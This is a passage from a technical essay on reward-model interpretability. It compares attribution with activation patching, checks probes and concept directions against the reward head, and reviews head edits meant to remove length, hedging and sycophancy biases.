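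The last MLP, mlp_L31, was among the ten largest terms for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in every combination of model and quality that Nadaf tabulates. A random order would put it there for about 31 pairs. On Skywork, other late MLPs ranked in the top ten nearly as often. For one Skywork helpfulness pair, the three largest terms were 5.60 for mlp_L31, 1.90 for mlp_L30 and 0.91 for mlp_L29. Across all the helpfulness pairs, the average gap in reward was 6.4.

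Skywork's ten largest terms were also nearly the same for every quality. Nadaf measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.88, so a typical pair of lists shared nine of their ten components. If nearly the same components rank highest for safety and for verbosity, the ranking doesn't help much in explaining how the model scores either one.

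The last MLP dominates partly because of its position. No layer comes after it, so it can affect the score only by writing along the readout direction w_r, and attribution captures its full effect. An early layer may write almost nothing along w_r but supply information to twenty later layers, and attribution does not credit it for that indirect effect.

### Comparing attribution with patching

Nadaf then tested whether the components with large terms also mattered most under activation patching. Using the first response pair for each of three qualities, Nadaf patched the output of each of the 64 attention layers and MLPs, one at a time, from the rejected response into the run on the preferred one.

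The comparison ranked the components once by absolute attribution and once by absolute patching effect. A Spearman correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Quality tested | Correlation on Skywork | Correlation on ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
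| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |

The means were −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the largest patching effects came from the beginning of the network: 30.31 for mlp_L0, 11.53 for mlp_L1 and 6.09 for attn_L0. The late MLPs that ranked highest by attribution had patching effects near zero. On the Skywork correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention in layers 9, 11 and 14. Nadaf concludes that attribution doesn't reliably predict causal importance, and advises researchers to use it for exploration and confirm important claims by patching.

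The sample is too small to establish how often the two rankings disagree. Each correlation comes from one pair of responses, and if both models received the same pairs, the whole result is based on only three. The p-values don't help much, because they treat the 64 components as independent observations. If attribution rose steadily with depth and patching effects fell steadily, the correlation would be −1 with a tiny p-value, but the data would contain only two trends, measured on one example. Nadaf acknowledges that the individual figures are rough but considers the overall conclusion robust because it recurs across six combinations of model and quality.

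Taking absolute values also discards the direction of a component's influence. A component might add 2 to the gap according to attribution, while patching it raises the preferred response's reward by 2. The comparison would count these results as agreeing, even though they imply opposite directions of influence. A signed comparison would test whether attribution can at least predict which way the reward moves.

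Rank correlations are also less informative when most components have little effect, because the order among those components is mostly noise. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared a different attribution method with patching across the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 prompts. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which the paper attributes to about 900 heads with negligible effects. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so it could explain ArmoRM's average but not Skywork's clearly negative helpfulness figure.

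### Direct and total effects

Attribution and patching can disagree even when both are correct, because they measure different quantities. Suppose the scale of the final normalisation is fixed, so that the reward is a plain sum of terms. Changing the output of component i changes its own term and may also change the term of every later component:

total effect = change in c_i + sum of the changes in all later terms

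Attribution gives the direct effect, which is the first part. Patching gives the total.

For example, one layer might write the number 3 into an entry that the head doesn't use, and the next layer might copy it into an entry that the head does use. The first layer would then have a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 3, because removing its output leaves the next layer nothing to copy.

Conversely, a component can have a direct effect but no total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes two simple networks where this happens. In one, a later component always subtracts whatever the earlier one wrote, so the output is zero whether or not the earlier one is present. In the other, a later component supplies the missing amount only when the earlier one fails.

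They found both patterns in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player plays, and measured each layer's direct effect on the predicted word with the normalisation held fixed. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the total effect. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. The direct effect was usually larger, which surprised them because removing a layer should remove its own contribution and also damage later layers.

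To find out why, McGrath and colleagues repeated the attribution after each replacement. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and later MLPs that had been lowering the word's score lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the disabled attention layer explained 92% of the variance in this compensation. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score.

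Early layers in that model had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Nadaf's results for mlp_L0 and mlp_L1 follow the same pattern, so they aren't evidence that either method is wrong.

The result also depends on the type of patching. Nadaf's comparison used noising, which puts activations from the rejected response into the run on the preferred one and tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising does the reverse and tests whether a component is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with logic gates. If an output needs A or B, noising A alone has no effect because B still works, while denoising A alone restores the output. If the output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

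*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised network. Such a network can contain a group of components where patching any one of them flips the model's decision, but removing any one does not. Since patching may also disagree with another causal method, it can't serve as the ground truth for judging attribution.

### Why the last MLP should agree

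No attention layer or MLP comes after mlp_L31, so its total effect has to equal its direct effect, apart from the change in the normalisation scale. The distinction between direct and total effects therefore does not explain the result for mlp_L31. Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that a model can do without a late MLP because parallel paths compensate, but nothing after mlp_L31 could compensate for its loss.

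If attribution gives mlp_L31 a term of 5.60, replacing its last-token output with its last-token output from the rejected response should lower the reward by roughly 5.60. The normalisation could change this figure, but the effect would be near zero only if the normalisation cancelled nearly all of it. McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, found that the last layers of their model had almost only direct effects.

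The likeliest explanation is the way the library aligns responses of different lengths. According to its documentation, it cuts the stored activations to the length of the run that receives them, then copies them position by position as far as both sequences extend. Suppose the prompt has 30 tokens and the two sequences have these lengths:

| | Preferred sequence | Rejected sequence | What the patch does at the preferred response's last token |
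|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 120 tokens | 80 tokens | Nothing: it stops at token 80 |
| Case B | 80 tokens | 120 tokens | Inserts token 80 of the rejected sequence, from the middle of the response |
| Case C | 100 tokens | 100 tokens | Inserts the rejected response's last token |

In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Tokens 1 to 30 are the same in both runs, so their activations are also the same, and patching them has no effect.

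In case A the patch changes tokens 31 to 80, but the reward head uses only token 120, the last one. Patching an early MLP can affect the score because later attention layers carry information from the changed tokens to the last token. Patching mlp_L31 would have exactly zero effect, however much that MLP contributed to the reward, because no attention layer follows it. MLPs just below it would also tend to have small effects, because few attention layers follow them. The procedure would therefore favour early layers even in a model whose late layers contributed most to the reward.

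In case B the patch does change the last token, but it inserts the wrong activation. Attribution compares the ends of the two responses, while the patch puts an activation from the middle of one response at the end of the other. The two methods use the same activations only in case C.

This explanation fits the reported pattern for the helpfulness pair if the preferred response was the longer one, which could be checked by comparing the two token counts. The attribution terms could also be wrong. If the code left out the gains g, the 5.60 would be measured along a slightly different direction from the one the model uses. In either case, the contrast between 5.60 and almost zero is better evidence of a fault in the experiment than of redundancy in the reward model.

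### Patching between two different texts

The effect of 30.31 for mlp_L0 is also suspiciously large. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the output of a patched run typically falls between the outputs of the two unpatched runs. The effect is almost five times the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected helpfulness responses, which was 6.4. If the gap for this pair was about average and the reward fell, the patched response scored about 24 points below the rejected one.

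A response containing the rejected text's information should not score far below the rejected text itself, so the patch more likely produced a state that does not occur in normal use. At each position, the residual stream still held the embedding of a word from one response, but the first MLP's output came from an unrelated word in the other. All later layers then processed this mixture.

The library includes a check for such cases. It fits a Gaussian distribution to a component's normal activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is more than 2. But typical distances grow with the number of entries in the vector. With 4,096 entries, an ordinary draw from the distribution is about √4096, or 64, from the mean, so the default threshold would flag almost every activation, including normal ones.

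Patching works best when the two inputs differ in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use prompts such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark, so any effect must involve the landmark. Two responses from RewardBench may differ in length, wording, structure and subject matter as well as quality. A large effect then shows that a component carried some difference between the texts, which may be unrelated to why one is better. This weakens the earlier claim that preference data are already suited to patching.

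Other researchers have dealt with prompts of unequal length in two ways. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses prompts with a fixed template, matches the section headings, and maps the tokens between headings proportionally. A token 40% of the way through a section in one prompt is paired with the token 40% of the way through that section in the other. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret drug names, keeps only prompts with the same number of tokens, which left 168 matched sets.

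Free-form responses have no shared headings, so equal length is the safer choice for reward models. The library's instructions contain a suitable example, in which the prompt is "What is 2+2?", the preferred response is "2+2 equals 4." and the rejected one is "2+2 equals 5." The responses differ in one digit, so every other token lines up.

### A test with an exact answer

The reward head allows a more direct test of attribution. Run one response through the model and save the final state h, its scale rms(h) and the component's output c at the last token. Subtract c from h just before the final normalisation, keep the saved scale, and compute the reward again. The drop in reward must be

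(g ⊙ w_r) · c / rms(h)

which is the component's exact term. No later layer runs again, so compensation can't affect the result. Any difference beyond rounding error means that the code is wrong, for example because it has left out the gains or used the wrong token.

Repeating the experiment with the normalisation recalculated shows how much the fixed scale matters. Suppose r − b is 10 and the last MLP's term is 5.60. With a fixed scale, removing the MLP leaves 4.40. If removing it also reduces the typical size of the entries to 80% of what it was, the normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining score is 4.40 / 0.8, or 5.50. The true drop is then 4.50 instead of 5.60.

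*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, an older language model, using the score of the correct next word. It compares the fixed-scale attribution with the change in that score after subtracting the head's output and recalculating the normalisation. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

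They also made a version of the model with a fixed scale, replacing the varying scale with its average at one place in the network at a time and training the model a little after each replacement. The error in this version was 0%. A copy with the same amount of extra training but its normalisation intact had an error of 58%, so the extra training doesn't account for the improvement.

The 49% may not apply to Skywork, which is much larger, uses a different kind of normalisation and produces a reward instead of word scores. But it shows that attribution can misestimate even the direct effect by a wide margin. Nobody appears to have measured the error in a reward model, though doing so would take only one run per response and some arithmetic on the saved outputs.

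Path patching can measure a component's direct effect on the model's output for a pair of responses. The researcher inserts the component's output from the rejected response and holds every other component at its value from the preferred one, so the change can't pass through later components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses this method because ordinary patching doesn't show whether a head affected the answer directly or through a later component. In a reward model, the researcher can compare the result with the difference between the component's exact terms for the two responses.

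The known readout direction can also help explain a large patching effect in an early layer. After patching mlp_L0, a researcher can recompute every later component's term and subtract its original value. With the scale fixed in both runs, these changes and the change in mlp_L0's own term must add up to the total effect. If a few late MLPs accounted for most of the 30.31 effect, they would be the components that turned the early disturbance into a lower score. The calculation would not show whether the disturbance was realistic, so the researcher would still need closely matched responses.

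### What each measurement is for

Researchers who study language models disagree about whether direct attribution or patching is more useful, partly because they ask different questions. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts whose examples contradict one another, and prefers direct attribution for finding the attention heads that resolve the conflict. Patching replaces a head's activations with those from a consistent prompt. Doing this to an earlier head that registers the conflict removes the conflict and improves the answer, so patching wrongly identifies that head as one that resolves conflicts.

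*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a transformer that recovers mathematical formulas from data and looks for the smallest set of its components that can perform a task. Direct attribution consistently produced larger circuits than patching did, and the paper notes that direct attribution gives no obvious point at which to cut off the list of components. A component can write along the output direction without being needed for the task.

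For a reward model, attribution identifies the components that put the score into the final state, not the ones that detected the good answer. A ranking led by the last MLP is therefore a poor guide to where to look for a concept such as safety. Patching is better suited to finding the components that detected the good answer, provided the responses are closely matched and the patch reaches the last token when it should.

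Nadaf's page for the library repeats the two averages without adding more pairs, and nobody else appears to have published a larger comparison, perhaps partly because patching is slow. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair on a data-centre GPU, so 200 pairs would take about 100 hours for one model and one quality.

Attribution patching takes much less computation, needing only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. Despite its name, it estimates the total effect that patching would measure, by multiplying the gradient of the output by the change in each activation. The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts the largest errors where the response curves most strongly. Strong curvature is likely when activations from one text are replaced with those from an entirely different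 one. A fixed normalisation wouldn't solve this, since Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in their modified GPT-2 than in the ordinary version.

A few hundred pairs of equal length that differ by a word or two would make the gradient estimate more reliable and fix the alignment problem. A researcher could first check that patching the last MLP reproduces its exact term and then compare signed effects at every depth.

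## Reward heads as a test of probes and concept directions

The reward head can also serve as a reference for probes, but the meaning of a comparison with w_r depends on the label the probe was trained to predict. A probe for the model's own score should recover w_r almost exactly, while a probe for response length may predict length perfectly and still have a different direction from w_r.

Two other labels fall between these: which of two responses the model scores higher, and which one people prefer. Across the four labels, w_r is a less suitable target the further the label is from the model's own score.

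### A ladder of four labels

No published study appears to have run all four tests on one reward model, although the tests need little more than saved activations and ordinary regression software. A researcher would run several thousand pairs of responses through the model and save the state at each response's last token, taken after the final normalisation, where the readout direction is exactly w_r.

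| Label | Should the probe's weights match w_r? | Likely reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own score | Yes, almost exactly | A bug, or too little variety in the data |
| Which response the model prefers | Yes, with enough pairs | Too few pairs, or a method that estimates another vector |
| Which response people prefer | Only if the head predicts their choices about as well as any direction could | The head has learned something else, or there are too few pairs |
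| A concept such as length | No | The concept and the score are different things |

The test with the model's own score is a positive control, because a failure points to the code or the data. One possible cause is the number format. Nadaf ran both reward models in bfloat16, which stores so few digits that a score between 8 and 16 has to be a multiple of 0.0625. Unregularised regression would fit this rounding error by putting large weights on directions along which the states vary little. Recomputing each score from the saved state at higher precision avoids the problem.

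For the model's preferences, the researcher subtracts one response's state from the other's, z = h_A − h_B, and labels the pair by the sign of w_r · z. Since w_r separates the two classes perfectly, it is still the right target for a probe's weights, but the label now records only which score was higher. This makes the test much more demanding. Suppose the entries of z are independent and equally variable, so that even the difference-in-means direction should equal w_r. With n pairs and d dimensions, its expected cosine with w_r is about

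1 / √(1 + πd / 2n)

For d = 4,096, that gives 0.31 with 695 pairs, 0.78 with 10,000 and 0.97 with 100,000. So a correct method could appear to fail on a dataset the size of Nadaf's. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. This changes these numbers and moves the difference-in-means target from w_r to Σw_r, where Σ is now the covariance of z.

This label would be useful for comparing probing methods. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies whether a language model follows its system prompt or its user when the two give conflicting instructions. It fits difference-in-means, a covariance-corrected version and logistic regression to the same activations. The three methods produce different directions, all of which separate the two outcomes cleanly. Nobody knows which direction the later layers of that model use, so the experiment can't rank the methods. In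 a reward model, the three directions could be compared with a known target.

Human preferences are a more complicated label. The Bradley-Terry loss from the first section is logistic regression on z without a constant term, so the reward head is a probe for human preference, trained along with the layers below it. If training had continued until no change to w_r could lower the loss, refitting a probe to the same pairs on the frozen activations would return w_r. But training often stops after one or two passes through the data, so even a probe fitted to the original pairs should be close to w_r but not identical. A probe fitted to the preferences of another group of judges may not match w_r at all.

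Comparing accuracy on new pairs helps to interpret a mismatch between the probe and the reward head. If the probe predicts people's choices better than the model's score does, the final state contains relevant information that the head doesn't use well. If the two are equally accurate, they may differ mainly in directions along which the final state varies little, which the covariance-weighted cosine would show. If the probe is less accurate, it probably needs more training data.

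The researcher should also check how well superficial facts predict the label. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a classifier given only facts about each prompt, such as the type of instruction, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 without activations. For human preferences, the comparable check would use only the lengths and formatting of the two responses.

A concept such as length has no fixed relation to w_r. Still, the head gives an exact answer to a different question. Let δ be the average final state of texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. Then

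w_r · δ = average score with the concept − average score without it

The cosine between a concept direction and w_r therefore has the same sign as the gap in average score. Anyone could find that sign by scoring the texts, without looking inside the model. The size of the cosine adds only information about how large the gap is relative to the distance between the two average activations. So even a high cosine doesn't show that the direction represents the concept its name suggests.

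### Six concept directions

Nadaf's library builds each concept direction from pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. It averages the differences between their states and scales the result to length 1. It then adds α times this vector to the state at the last token, for six values of α between −2 and 2, and fits a line to the resulting changes in reward.

The cosines and slopes below are Nadaf's, and the ratio is the slope divided by the cosine.

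| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
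| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

On Skywork, the reward rose almost linearly as α increased. Nadaf considers this a strong sign that the model represents each concept as a linear direction, at least locally.

A simpler explanation may be that the slopes largely follow from the cosines. Adding αv to a state just before the reward head changes the reward by α(w_r · v), which is α times the cosine times the length of w_r. The slope divided by the cosine should therefore be the same for every concept, and on Skywork it is about 2.9 for all six.

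This explanation holds only if the library added the vectors at the end of the network. By default it extracts and adds them at the final layer, and Nadaf names no other layer for these results. The final normalisation still comes afterwards, but the line would stay almost straight. If a state's entries have a typical size of 1, the 4,096-entry state has length 64, and adding a vector of length 2 changes that length by about 3% at most. The constant should then be roughly the length of w_r, multiplied by a typical gain and divided by rms(h). Anyone with the model could check whether this comes to 2.9.

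A meaningless vector would also produce a straight line at this layer. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with w_r, so its slope would be about 0.05. To learn about a concept, the researcher would have to add the vector at an earlier layer, where the rest of the network can transform it, and compare the result with random vectors of the same length.

The ArmoRM ratios vary by more than a factor of two, probably because the library computes the cosines with the average of the 19 directions instead of the true readout direction. The same approximation may explain the small cosines, which Nadaf takes as a sign that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept.

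The signs of the Skywork cosines are also puzzling, because the confidence and hedging directions both raise the reward even though the two concepts are close to opposites. By the identity above, and ignoring small effects of the normalisation, Skywork must on average have scored both the confident and the hedging examples above their respective counterparts. The most likely reason is that the examples with the named concept were also better responses in other ways, so all six directions contain a general component for quality.

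Another of Nadaf's results supports this reading. The library also builds directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity by subtracting rejected from preferred responses. On Skywork, the cosine similarities between these four directions range from 0.53 to 0.92, as expected if they all share a component that separates better responses from worse ones.

The library also tests for biases directly by scoring two versions of a response with the same content. Skywork gave lower scores to more confident versions and to longer ones, with effect sizes of −2.08 and −1.13 standard deviations, although the confidence and verbosity directions both have positive cosines. The effect sizes are unreliable because the tests used only two and three pairs, but the tests show that the sign of a concept's cosine can depend on which examples the researcher chose.

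The choice of examples can determine the sign of the cosine. Keeping only pairs in which both responses receive the same score makes it zero, and keeping only pairs in which the response with the concept scores higher makes it positive.

### Editing the head to remove a flaw

The same selection effect occurs in a method for repairing reward models. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one that might fool a reward model. About two thirds come from law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers drafted or revised the good responses, and a language model rewrote each one to contain a single flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The flawed versions had on average 1% more words, so length alone can't explain a model's mistakes.

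Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. They were much less accurate on some flaws. For example, when the flawed response left out appropriate caveats, one model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time.

To repair a model, Liu and colleagues pick the three or four professional subcategories where it does worst. In each, they keep the training pairs where the flawed response scored higher, which they call fooled pairs. They average the shift in the final state from the good response to the flawed one and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction v_k. They then find the subspace that these directions span, and subtract the part of w_r inside it:

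w_new = w_r − αPw_r

Here P is the projection onto the subspace and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the new head no longer responds to any of the directions. The edit leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

On the targeted subcategories, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on new pairs, but their results for individual models average 24.0 points and range from 15 to 36. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs helped less in every model. Liu and colleagues also state that all eight models improved on the untargeted subcategories, but their results show three of them falling by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

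Some of the improvement on the training pairs follows from the algebra of the edit. At α = 1, the average score gap among the fooled pairs in each targeted subcategory becomes exactly zero. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model on a development set, and all eight values were above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50. With α above 1, the edited head penalises the shift towards a flawed response that the original head rewarded. At α = 2.5, the penalty is one and a half times as large as the original reward. The edit therefore works partly by adding a detector for flawed responses, not only by removing something the model had relied on.

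The gains on new pairs, which do not follow from the algebra, show that the directions apply beyond the few examples used to estimate them, at least within the same kind of flaw.

Liu and colleagues also compared directions from all the training pairs with directions from the fooled pairs alone. The average cosine with w_r rose from −0.05 to +0.24. They take the increase as evidence that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards in a flawed response. But the filter guarantees a positive cosine. A pair is fooled only if

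w_r · (h_flawed − h_good) > 0

and an average of shifts that all have a positive dot product with w_r must have one too. The inequality leaves open how large the cosine will be, but a simple model suggests that 0.24 is not surprising. Each subcategory had about 20 training pairs. If the models erred on these about as often as on the test pairs, around eight were fooled. Suppose the shifts were pure noise, equally large in 100 independent directions, one of which is w_r. Eight shifts that happened to raise the score would average about 0.80 standard deviations along w_r and typically 0.35 along each of the other 99. Their cosine with w_r would be about 0.22.

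Real shifts are not pure noise, and the baseline cosine depends on how the activations vary, so the researcher should measure it. One way is to take pairs of equally good responses, keep those where the first happens to score higher, and calculate the cosine in the same way. Only the excess over that baseline would be evidence about flawed responses.

The filter still makes sense for editing. In four of the eight models, the directions from all the pairs had a negative average cosine with w_r, so the shift towards a flawed response usually lowered the score. Editing out those directions would have removed a necessary penalty on flawed responses.

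Liu and colleagues also conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact, which is hard to reconcile with the linearity of the head. They split each v_k into a part along a general style direction, estimated from long and short responses, and a remainder. Removing the style direction alone changed accuracy on the targeted subcategories by −0.8 points, removing the remainder alone changed it by +5.3, and removing the full direction changed it by +16.7.

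In a linear head, though, contributions to the score add up, while changes in accuracy may not, because a wrongly ranked pair becomes correct only when its gap changes sign. Removing two parts together can therefore correct a choice that removing either alone would not, even if the parts do not interact. Suppose a flawed response scores 1.0 higher than the better one, with 0.5 from style and 0.5 from the remainder, and let α be 1.25. Removing either part lowers the gap to 0.375, so the model still chooses wrongly. Removing both lowers it to −0.25, and the model chooses correctly.

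### Which biases a single direction can remove

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, apply the same algebra to biases with familiar names. They take a difference-in-means direction p of length 1 and remove it from the final state instead of from the head. The score is the same either way, because

w_r · (h − (p · h)p) = (w_r − (w_r · p)p) · h

They tested five reward models: three from the second Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older, much weaker one based on DeBERTa.

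To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues compared short and long correct solutions to school maths problems. A model without the bias should prefer each to a wrong answer equally often. The Allen Institute model preferred the short solution 81% of the time but the long one only 56% of the time. Three of the other models also penalised length, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for the older tendency to reward it. After the researchers removed the length direction, the Allen Institute model preferred the short solution 82% of the time and the long one 76% of the time. The older model had the opposite bias, preferring the long solution 84% of the time and the short one 50% of the time. Removing the direction lowered both figures to about 46%, because the model still lacked the mathematical ability to recognise correct solutions.

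Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. After the edit, this penalty was between −1.5 and 1.8 points in the four newer models. They still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they ranked correctly, so the edit did not simply make them favour answers that expressed doubt.

Bias towards an answer's position in a list was only partly removed. In the older model, the spread in accuracy across the four positions on maths questions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The changes were much smaller in the newer models, and in one Skywork model the spread rose from 7.6 to 7.7 points.

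The method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built a direction from responses that agree or disagree with an answer the user suggests. Removing it often made the models less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but also less likely to accept right ones. In one Skywork model on the BigBench questions, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while acceptance of right ones fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the Allen Institute model on maths questions, acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and acceptance of right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

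The probe may still have found the right direction. A linear head gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. To reward agreement only when the user is right, it would need a direction in the final state that distinguishes the two cases. Fein and colleagues trained classifiers to find one and got AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.77. Useful and harmful agreement seem to share a direction in these models, so deleting it affects both.

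They also classify sensitivity to writing style as resistant to linear correction, but on much weaker evidence. They measured how strongly each reward correlates with a text's resemblance to the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.37 in one case. They don't report removing a style direction and measuring the rewards again.

Fein and colleagues ran a separate test meant to support the distinction between simple and complex biases. They trained a classifier for each bias, deleted its weight vector from the activations, and trained another. The AUROC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style, and from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54 for position, which they count as simple. These results don't separate the two biases very clearly. In the smallest Skywork model, length was still detectable after the deletion, with an AUROC of 0.77, even though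 removing the difference-in-means direction had reduced the model's length bias. As the two-entry example showed, deleting a classifier's weight vector can leave readable information behind, so the effect on the reward is a better measure of whether an edit reduces a bias.

### What else the removed direction contained

An edit that fixes the intended bias may also remove something useful. Fein and colleagues checked for this on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. Average accuracy was 70.1% before the edits, 69.3% after removing length or position, and 70.1% after removing expressions of doubt. They counted an edit as harmless if accuracy fell by less than 5 points, which is rather generous, since only about 5 points separated the five best models there.

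Accuracy can also stay almost the same when the scores change a lot. In one Skywork model, removing the doubt direction reduced the average gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench2 from 20.2 to 5.2 but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Fein and colleagues interpret such narrowing as the removal of spurious correlations that had inflated the rewards. But phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" seem unlikely to have accounted for three quarters of the gap across a general benchmark. The direction probably also contained a broad component for quality, like the concept directions in Nadaf's experiment, and the rest of w_r was enough to keep the ranking.

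The effect of an edit also depends on its strength. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence and measured the correlation between a model's preference for "high" over "low" confidence and the correctness of the answer. In one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with full removal, then fell to 0.01 when they subtracted 1.5 times the component. In another, it was 0.35 after half removal and 0.13 after full removal, so the direction in that model evidently carried information about correctness.

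A fixed set of test pairs can't reveal every side effect, because developers use reward models to train language models, which then produce new kinds of responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a Skywork reward with an explicit length penalty rather than a probe direction. The average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also stated more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

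They prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on the language model trained against the reward. They propose measuring the features of responses that the corrected reward selects or that a model trained against it produces, including features the correction did not target.

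Fein and colleagues did part of this by generating 64 responses to each prompt and selecting the one that the edited reward model scored highest. With the length direction removed, the selected responses beat the original model's selections in a length-adjusted comparison for four of the five reward models. The exception was the Allen Institute model, with a win rate of 46%. Average accuracy on maths questions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but essentially all of that gain came from the older model.

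### Heads that come with labels

Unlike a single reward head, ArmoRM has 19 directions with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced ArmoRM, explains that these heads are themselves linear probes. Its developers froze an existing reward model and used ordinary linear regression to predict the ratings for each objective from the final state. A researcher who compared a probe for correctness with the head for correctness would therefore be comparing one probe with another.

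We know exactly which vector produces the reward head's "correctness" score, but whether that score measures correctness needs the same tests as any other probe. If a new probe fitted to the same ratings and activations with the same regression matches the head, that confirms only that the code works.

There is some reason to doubt the scores themselves. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compares correlations between ArmoRM's scores with correlations between the original ratings in its training data. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.853 in the ratings but 0.982 in ArmoRM's scores, so the variance in one that the other leaves unexplained drops from 27% to less than 4%. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell instead, from 0.256 in the ratings to −0.068 in the scores.

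The two sets of figures come from different responses, which may explain part of the change. ArmoRM also corrects for verbosity, which would affect the second comparison if the scores were taken after that correction. Still, regression on a frozen reward model could easily produce heads that resemble one another. The original training shaped the final state to predict overall preference, so the regression may have found little information specific to correctness. Random disagreement among the raters also lowers correlations between ratings, but mostly averages out in the fitted scores.

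Training the heads jointly with an overall preference head may make their labels even less accurate. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) recommends joint training because it makes the separate objectives less vulnerable to superficial features of style. When the preference head scores one response higher, training gradually adjusts the other heads to score it higher too. That may improve the model's judgements, but a head labelled "verbosity" could then partly measure which response is better.

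A researcher could test whether a reward head measures the quality it is named for by using pairs of responses that differ only in that quality. Changing one digit in a correct calculation should lower the correctness score more than the coherence or verbosity score, when each change is measured relative to that score's usual variation. Adding a true but unnecessary sentence should raise the verbosity score and leave the correctness score almost unchanged. If the helpfulness and correctness scores moved together in every such test, the two heads would be measuring nearly the same thing.

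Researchers studying the final reward don't need to approximate its readout direction by averaging the 19 directions. ArmoRM's mixing proportions depend only on the prompt, so a researcher can read them off for each prompt and combine the heads accordingly, including the verbosity correction. This gives an exact readout direction for every response to that prompt. Repeating the concept experiment with these directions would show whether the ArmoRM ratios become as uniform as the ones on Skywork.

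## Reward heads as a test of sparse dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands of directions without anyone naming a concept first. In an ordinary language model, it is hard to measure how much each direction affects a given output. In a reward model, w_r gives the exact contribution to the reward from each direction and, more usefully, from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture.

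### Splitting the score among latents

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a reward model's final states, taken after the final normalisation, where the readout direction is exactly w_r. Each state is then a constant vector, plus the directions of the active latents, plus whatever the SAE missed:

h = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i + e

Here d_i is the direction of latent i, f_i is its activation, and e is the error. Taking the dot product with w_r and adding the head's constant gives the score:

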